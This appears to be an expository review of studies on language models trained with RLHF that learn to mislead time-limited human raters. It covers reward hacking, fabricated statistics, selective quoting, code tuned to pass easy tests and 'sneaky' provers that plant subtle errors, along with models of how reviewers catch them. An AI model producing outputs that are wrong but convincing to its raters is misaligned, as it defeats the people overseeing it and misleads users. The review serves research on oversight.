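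The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

Training barely changed how often the models were right. The raters might simply have become more generous toward all outputs, but the published figures suggest otherwise. Every wrong verdict is either a false approval or a false alarm, so if the number of right outputs stayed the same, then

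change in wrong outputs approved = (change in approvals + change in wrong verdicts) / 2

change in right outputs approved = (change in approvals − change in wrong verdicts) / 2

For every 100 programs, raters approved about 14 more wrong ones after training and no more correct ones. For every 100 answers about stories, they approved about 8 more wrong ones and 1 more correct one under the general reward, and 11 more wrong ones and 5 fewer correct ones under the task-specific reward. Nearly all the extra approvals therefore went to wrong outputs, and the raters had become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

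Wen and colleagues' raters were right only 57% to 59% of the time before the model's task-specific training and 41.5% of the time after it, which is worse than guessing. Parrish and colleagues' raters, who had at most 90 seconds with a story and saw no argument, were right 68% of the time. The two studies differed in people, questions and scoring, but a one-sided argument may have hurt raters' accuracy more than the extra minute and a half helped it. Wen and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no group that judged the answers without an argument.

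Most raters made more errors, not just a few gullible ones. Error rates rose for 71% of raters under the task-specific reward, 76% under the general reward and 90% of those evaluating programs. The increase for programs was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), which isn't surprising with ten raters.

The raters also didn't put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on the story questions before and after the model was trained. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. They probably took the extra 18 seconds because the material was harder, so the difference doesn't show that more time is useless.

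### How the wrong outputs got through

The story model already invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. Training made the invented evidence more convincing. In an argument about the finances of open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics, which the rater took as proof. The trained model was also more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters easily noticed.

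Some of the trained model's arguments used real passages selectively, which is harder to catch than inventing a quotation. A rater can search the story for an invented quotation and find in seconds that it isn't there, and software like Michael and colleagues' can do this automatically. To notice that a real quotation is selective, the rater has to know what the rest of the story says.

In the programming task, raters often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, such as a line that reads past the end of a list. The trained model wrote fewer lines like that. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated logic. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, and training had rewarded the model for writing programs that passed simple tests.

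In one case, a wrong program passed all four of the rater's tests, and the rater was certain it was correct. The program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, so its chance of passing four of them picked at random would have been about 0.268⁴, or 1 in 200. The rater's tests must have been much easier than the dataset's, so the program would probably have passed a fifth test of the same kind too.

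Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the gold labels and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. The models became more accurate, and false approvals rose much less than with the stand-in rewards. Raters judging programs became more confident and better calibrated. Because the reward depended only on the answer, the arguments about stories were generally unconvincing, and raters often chose "unsure". This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than optimization alone, made the outputs misleading.

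### The reward model that never saw the story

The experiment is less realistic than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words) during training, about a tenth of the average length. When they used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, it found too little information to answer the questions in 86% to 88% of cases.

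The reward models had even less information, only the question, the two answers and the argument, with none of the story. In most cases, the model being trained couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it. The model being trained could therefore earn more reward dependably only by writing arguments that sounded right.

When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. One would expect this from a model that guesses and then justifies its guess.

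They then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had ended at around 50%. They no longer saw reward hacking, which they defined as the reward going up while accuracy went down.

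Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing story text, but their results don't support this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking didn't return. The newer model or the new instructions could therefore have been enough to prevent it.

Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking also leaves out the outcome that matters most for raters, which is that a model's remaining wrong answers can become more persuasive even as the model becomes more accurate overall. Testing for this would require human raters, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study.

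Better accuracy would still slightly reduce the number of wrong answers that raters approve, even if each wrong answer were more likely to be approved. If raters approved 70.2% of the repaired model's wrong answers, as they did in the original experiment, and 28% of its answers were wrong, they would approve about 20 wrong answers in every 100 answers. The untrained model was wrong 51% of the time, so a false approval rate of 46.7% would give about 24.

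### The reply, and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose. Real raters in a hurry can't check a long text, so the team had a reward model judge without one. Khan and colleagues' raters hadn't seen the stories either. Wen and colleagues also pointed out that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they had never instructed the models to deceive people or directly rewarded them for it.

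This is a reasonable defense of the reward model, which behaved like a rater who never looks anything up. But Khan and colleagues' raters had software that verified quotations, and many of them heard from an opposing debater. The reply is less convincing about the model that wrote the answers, because a developer who wants correct answers about a story wouldn't normally hide most of it from that model. The original paper also described the training as standard and didn't mention these choices.

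The programming experiment is more reliable. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But the reward came from running the programs on real tests, so the experiment didn't have the story task's main flaw. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect on programs, but they didn't fix these problems and rerun the experiment.

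The critique doesn't invalidate the measurements of the human raters. Raters who had the whole story approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, so the experiment is still good evidence that training for approval can produce outputs that mislead careful people who have three or ten minutes to check them. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF usually does so, especially when the model and its reward model have the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

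### Correct solutions that are hard to check

Training can also make outputs harder to judge without making them persuasive. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems, solely for correct final answers. It became much more accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible.

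The researchers had 75 contractors judge solutions from different stages of training, with a strict limit of 45 seconds per solution. The contractors had to decide whether the whole solution was valid, without scratch paper, a calculator or the internet. The researchers warned them in the instructions that they might not have time to read everything. The researchers balanced right and wrong solutions and assigned them at random. They collected 15,983 judgments, about 213 per person, and left out four contractors who did no better than chance.

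Contractors could reliably tell which of the starting model's solutions were correct. After the model was trained for correctness alone, they judged its solutions less accurately and took longer to reach correct judgments. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, which are the ones where a reviewer is most needed.

Wen and colleagues found the opposite for programs, where raters became better calibrated after training on gold labels. One possible reason is that a program has to run, so the model can't fill it with nonsense without losing its reward. In the math experiment, the reward depended only on the final number, so the model could write almost anything before it. The programmers also had ten minutes and could run the code.

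### Training for checkability

Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep solutions readable by training a model called the prover against a much smaller model called the verifier. In their main experiment, the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used to train it. The two took turns:

1. The verifier learned to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
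2. The prover wrote new solutions in one of two roles, assigned at random. In the "helpful" role, it had to solve the problem correctly. In the "sneaky" role, it had to write a wrong solution that the verifier would accept.
3. The researchers added the prover's solutions to the verifier's training data and started the next round.

The prover's reward depended on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem:

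reward = V′ if the solution scored above average and fitted the role

reward = −V′ if it scored above average but didn't fit the role

reward = −1 if it didn't score above average

A correct but confusing solution could therefore earn a penalty even in the helpful role. The sneaky solutions trained the verifier on convincing mistakes, so the prover couldn't rely on the same tricks in later rounds. The method needs gold labels during training, so it is hard to use on questions without checkable answers.

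With this training, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions each round. By the end, they were as good at judging them as they were at judging the starting model's solutions, even though the prover now solved far more problems. This counts against the idea that solutions get harder to judge simply because a model gets better at math.

The prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". A follow-up paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), proposes to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a form that is easier to check. Early results suggest that this can improve legibility without reducing accuracy, but the paper leaves tests with human raters to future work.

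The size of the verifier also seems to matter. When it was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues caution that better training settings might have fixed both problems.

### Deliberate mistakes and a flawed pilot

A problem about two roommates splitting the cost of paint shows how subtle the error in a sneaky solution can be. They need to cover 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The sneaky solution adds up the areas correctly, then gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons, so each roommate pays $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need three gallons and each pays $75. Everything else is sound, and a rater who redoes the division will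 find the mistake.

Kirchner and colleagues report in their summary that people became worse at judging sneaky solutions as training went on. The evidence comes from a pilot study that they describe in an appendix as potentially flawed. Only ten contractors took part. They had a minute to judge each solution and went through the rounds in order over a month. Tired or bored contractors would have done worse on the later rounds even if the solutions hadn't changed. Practice would have improved their judgments, so the true decline could also be larger than it appeared.

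GPT-4's ratings provide some independent support. When it rated small portions of each sneaky solution, the worst portion stayed clearly faulty from round to round, but the average rating rose. The mistakes had become more isolated, as in the paint problem, which should make them harder for a hurried person to find. However, these ratings don't measure how often people miss them.

The same pilot included a prover trained only to get high scores from the verifier, whether or not its solutions were right. This training is closer to ordinary RLHF. The contractors' accuracy didn't change significantly over three rounds, but the pilot was small and used a fixed order, so this is weak evidence that such training is harmless.

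### Nobody randomized the time limit

Neither Wen and colleagues nor Kirchner and colleagues randomly assigned different time limits. The story raters all had three minutes, the programmers ten, and the contractors in the main math experiment 45 seconds. Comparing these groups can't reveal the effect of time because the tasks, raters and kinds of training also differed.

The time limits probably affected the results. The story raters used all of their three minutes, enough to read perhaps a fifth of a typical story. The programmers averaged more than nine minutes out of ten, so many must have finished close to the limit. These experiments can't show whether raters with more time would have caught many of the errors they missed or found the wrong answers even more convincing.

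More recent work hasn't filled this gap. The closest comparison, *DecepChain* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found no consistent drop in trust when raters had three minutes instead of 30 seconds to look at wrong reasoning that a model had learned to make look sound. However, the raters given three minutes were five new people, apparently not randomly assigned, and raters judged whether the reasoning was plausible, not whether it was correct.

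*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) varied the explanations shown with an AI's answer and measured "false trust", the share of approved answers that were wrong, which differs from the false approval rate. False trust was very high when the explanation only supported the answer, and lowest when it gave points for and against. This fits the debate experiments, in which people did better after hearing both sides, but it doesn't show whether more time would have helped those who saw only one.

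A proper test would need a lot of rating time. Suppose training raises false approvals by 24 percentage points among raters with three minutes, and researchers want to know whether 15 minutes would halve that increase. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, they would need roughly 500 judgments of wrong outputs in each of four groups (before and after training, at each time limit). If raters use all their time, that would take about 300 hours, twice as long as Wen and colleagues' whole human study. Judging enough correct outputs to measure false alarms could double the total.

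## How optimization against raters changes the value of extra time

Nobody has run that experiment, but a small model can suggest what it might find. The model is only an illustration, with made-up rates and proportions. It comes from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things, and treats an error as the hidden thing. The chance that a rater finds an error within t minutes is

P(t) = 1 − exp(−ct)

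where c is the detection rate for that kind of error, so the rater needs 1/c minutes on average to find it. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) describes this curve as one of the most frequently used in the field. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies it to the time people spend checking AI drafts.

Suppose 60% of errors are obvious (c = 1 per minute), 30% are subtle (c = 0.1) and 10% are invisible to this rater however long the review lasts (c = 0). The share found is then:

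5 minutes: 0.6 × (1 − e^−5) + 0.3 × (1 − e^−0.5) + 0.1 × 0 = 0.596 + 0.118 = 71%

20 minutes: 0.6 × (1 − e^−20) + 0.3 × (1 − e^−2) + 0.1 × 0 = 0.600 + 0.259 = 86%

If training or selection leaves only errors that have survived a five-minute review, 286 of 1,000 errors remain: 4 obvious, 182 subtle and 100 invisible. A further review would catch 76 of these (26%) in five minutes or 161 (56%) in 20 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for errors that have survived more reviews.

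| Five-minute reviews survived | Obvious | Subtle | Invisible | Found in 5 minutes | Found in 20 minutes | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 71.4% | 85.9% | 14.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 182 | 100 | 26.4% | 56.4% | 30.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 110 | 100 | 20.7% | 45.4% | 24.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 41 | 100 | 11.4% | 25.0% | 13.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 100 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 0.9 |

Mild selection makes extra time more valuable because it removes the obvious errors, which a rater would have found in five minutes. Most of the remaining errors are subtle, and another 15 minutes can reveal them. Heavy selection removes the subtle errors too, leaving almost none that this rater could ever find. Even after mild selection, extra time makes up only part of the loss in detection. The 20-minute rater misses 44% of the selected errors, compared with 14% of the original ones.

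Heavy selection doesn't take many attempts, since one error in ten is invisible to the rater from the start. If a model wrote 16 wrong drafts, as many drafts as GPT-4 Turbo wrote for each argument in Khan and colleagues' debates, there would be an 81% chance (1 − 0.9^16) that at least one contained an invisible error. The selector would still have to pick that draft, which is hard without knowing what the rater can't see.

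### Where the model could be wrong

The model assumes that each review is a fresh attempt, so ten five-minute reviews find as much as one 50-minute review. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that this follows from the exponential curve if the rounds are independent, but people's attempts may not be. In *Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024), people looked for a letter T among Ls and saw every display twice. When the letters were clear, missing a T once hardly predicted whether the same person would miss it again. When some letters were faint, people tended to miss the same Ts twice. Drawing a box around every letter reduced these repeated misses but slowed people down. A dot or square that moved around the display to guide their attention didn't help.

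Li and colleagues estimate the share of targets that a person can't find with

d = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂)

where P₁ and P₂ are the shares missed on each attempt and P₁₂ is the share missed both times. A company could use the same method by having raters review outputs with known errors twice. It would need to give them enough time, though. In the illustration, two five-minute reviews would put the invisible share at 20%, twice the true figure, because the formula counts many slow-to-find errors as impossible to find. Two 20-minute reviews would give 10.4%.

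Evidence supports using different rates for different kinds of error. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people missed 36.6% of targets defined by a category, but only 3.6% of specific targets. A rate could also change during a review, falling with fatigue or rising once the rater finds the right page of a source. If the chance of finding a subtle error were 1 − exp(−0.01t²), which rises slowly at first, extending a review from five to 20 minutes would add 23 percentage points to overall detection in the unselected case instead of 14.5.

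The model also leaves out false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the extra 15 minutes raise the false alarm rate by two percentage points. Raters would wrongly reject 18 more correct outputs. They would also catch about 15 more wrong ones with no selection, 30 after mild selection and only one after heavy selection.

Finally, the model assumes that persuasive text affects neither the time available for checking nor the rater's confidence. The first effect would make extra time more valuable and the second less. If a long, padded answer takes four minutes to read before checking can begin, a five-minute review leaves one minute for checking and a 20-minute review leaves 16. Detection of the original mix of errors then rises from 41% to 84%, a much larger gain than when reading time is ignored.

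A convincing answer could instead make the rater stop looking. Suppose the rater becomes convinced at a rate of h per minute and never doubts the answer again. The chance of finding an error first is

P(t) = c / (c + h) × (1 − exp(−(c + h)t))

If h is 0.2, meaning that an answer that looks error-free would convince the rater in five minutes on average, extending the review from five minutes to 20 raises detection only from 58% to 60%, even though none of the errors has become harder to see. A required checklist might help because it would keep the rater checking.

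There is some evidence that optimized answers increase raters' confidence. In Wen and colleagues' study, raters were more often 100% confident that a wrong answer about a story was correct when the model had been trained with RLHF. For wrong programs, approvals increased mainly at 75% confidence. But the story raters still used their full three minutes, so they didn't give up early. In Parrish and colleagues' pilot, longer time limits barely helped people who saw arguments, but this doesn't settle which effect matters more.

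### Trust and the decision to check

Raters with 20 minutes may not use them. Lijo works out how long it is worth checking an AI's draft when a missed error costs time later. If q is the chance that the draft is wrong, k is the average time needed to find an error, D is the time lost to a missed error and R is the time needed to repair one that the checker finds, the best checking time is

V = k × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = k / (D − R)

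If q is below q₀, checking isn't worthwhile. With Lijo's example values (k = 5 minutes, D = 600 and R = 10), q₀ is about 0.85%. For an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, the best checking time is about 12 minutes, which leaves errors in 0.85% of drafts. Someone who believes this AI is wrong only 1% of the time would check for 50 seconds and let errors through in 8.5% of drafts.

That person appears to save more than 11 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. Someone who underestimates the AI by the same factor loses only about seven minutes. Persuasive outputs could therefore do harm by giving a rater the impression that the model is usually right, even before the rater starts reading the next output.

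In the formula, heavy optimization can also make time less valuable by making errors slower to find. As errors take longer to find, the best checking time first increases, from 12 minutes when k is 5 to 18 when k is 10 and 22 when k is 20. It then falls to 16 minutes when k is 40 and to zero when k reaches 59, even though the model is still wrong 10% of the time.

Lijo tested the effect of overtrust in an experiment with a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer. The model checked short AI-written briefs containing nine financial figures, and could look up the source of one figure at a time. In a preliminary test with 25 faulty briefs at each lookup limit, it caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. An exponential curve fitted these results better than a straight line, but the fit was rough, giving about 62% at three lookups instead of the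 observed 48%.

In the main comparison, 12 of 40 briefs contained an error. When the reviewer knew the true error rate of 30%, it caught all 12. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average and missed nine of the 12. Checking less was reasonable given what the reviewer had been told. The instructions counted a lookup as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so at a 3% error rate a full check would take 27 minutes to avoid an expected loss of 18 minutes.

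The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so overtrust led it to miss the error by making it check less. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

People may respond differently. The closest human evidence that Lijo discusses is an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants did a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time, compared with 38 minutes and 84.5% for those without AI. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have sensibly checked little because the stakes were low. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers, who ranked checking the tests for risky behavior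 higher among their uses of time, and writing feedback lower, when an AI had written the code. This suggests that knowing an AI wrote the code makes some reviewers more careful about particular risks, though the evidence is self-reported.

Tight deadlines could make the problem worse. Huang and colleagues calculate that rational workers who are poor at finding errors may hand a task to an AI and skip the checking when they don't have enough time to do the task themselves. Overestimating the AI makes this more common. These are predictions rather than observations of real workers.

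### Retraining against slower raters

So far, the slower rater has been judging a model trained on faster raters' judgments. If developers use the slower ratings for the next round of training, the model should learn to be correct more often, because those ratings contain fewer false approvals. But the errors that still get approved will be the ones raters miss even with 20 minutes to check.

To see how these effects might balance, suppose that half of a model's outputs are wrong, raters never reject a correct one, and training makes the model produce only outputs like those they approved:

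| | Trained on 5-minute ratings | Trained on 20-minute ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs after training | 22% | 12% |
| Share of these caught by a new 20-minute review | 56% | 25% |
| Outputs that are wrong and pass that review | 9.7% | 9.2% |

The slower ratings nearly halve the number of wrong outputs, which greatly benefits anyone who uses the model without checking it. But almost as many still get past a careful rater of the same kind, because most of these contain invisible errors. A developer who measured the value of 20-minute reviews before retraining would expect them to catch 56% of errors, then find that they caught only 25%.

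Real training changes the model as well as filtering its outputs. The model could learn to solve the problems, or it could learn a way of hiding mistakes that works on many problems. Better ratings favor correct answers only if the model has the information and ability to produce them. For example, a model given only a tenth of a story can't learn to answer questions about the rest, however good the ratings are.

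Removing the time limit isn't enough to make ratings reliable. False approvals rose even when Wen and colleagues' reward model was trained on ratings from people with no time limit, because those people hadn't seen the stories and couldn't learn what was in them by taking longer. Training on gold labels worked better, so the quality of the information behind a rating seems to matter at least as much as the time spent on it.

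### A longer look or a second rater

A second rater with different knowledge may be able to see errors that are invisible to the first. Suppose the first rater has spent t minutes on an output and there are s minutes left. For each kind of error i, let wᵢ be its share of all errors, aᵢ the first rater's detection rate and bᵢ the second's. If an output fails whenever either rater finds an error, then:

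missed after a longer look = Σ wᵢ exp(−aᵢt) exp(−aᵢs)

missed with a second rater = Σ wᵢ exp(−aᵢt) exp(−bᵢs)

The second rater is the better choice when the second sum is smaller. The second rater only has to be better at finding the errors that the first missed, and can be worse at finding errors in general.

With the original mix of errors, if the first rater has worked for five minutes and continues for the remaining 15, 14.1% of errors remain. If a second rater takes over for those 15 minutes, and is half as fast at finding the subtle errors (b = 0.05) but can find the ones that are invisible to the first (b = 0.1), 10.8% remain. If the second rater needs four of the 15 minutes to read the material, 13.8% remain, and the advantage almost disappears.

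Heavy selection against the first rater makes it much easier to choose between giving that rater more time and adding a second rater. Among errors that have survived ten of the first rater's reviews, another 15 minutes from that rater would catch 1.5%, while 15 minutes from the second would catch 77%. This advantage lasts only until training also selects for errors that the second rater misses.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues prove a more general result in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000). If two passes with one method would leave as many faults as two passes with another, one pass with each leaves fewer. They illustrate this with students who looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway signaling programs, 27 by reading the code and 36 by running tests. In the second program, 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers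 missed one fault, and 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers missed another.

| Expected share of faults missed | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readings | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two rounds of testing | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |

The researchers calculated these figures from how often individual students missed each fault, and nobody checked a program twice. The students were also looking for ordinary mistakes. Still, using each method once came out ahead in both programs, even though testing was the weaker method. But if one rater is much better at finding nearly every kind of error, two looks from that rater can beat one from each. To find out which works better, a company could take outputs with known errors that the first rater has approved, then compare how many errors the second rater catches with how many the first catches on a second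 look.
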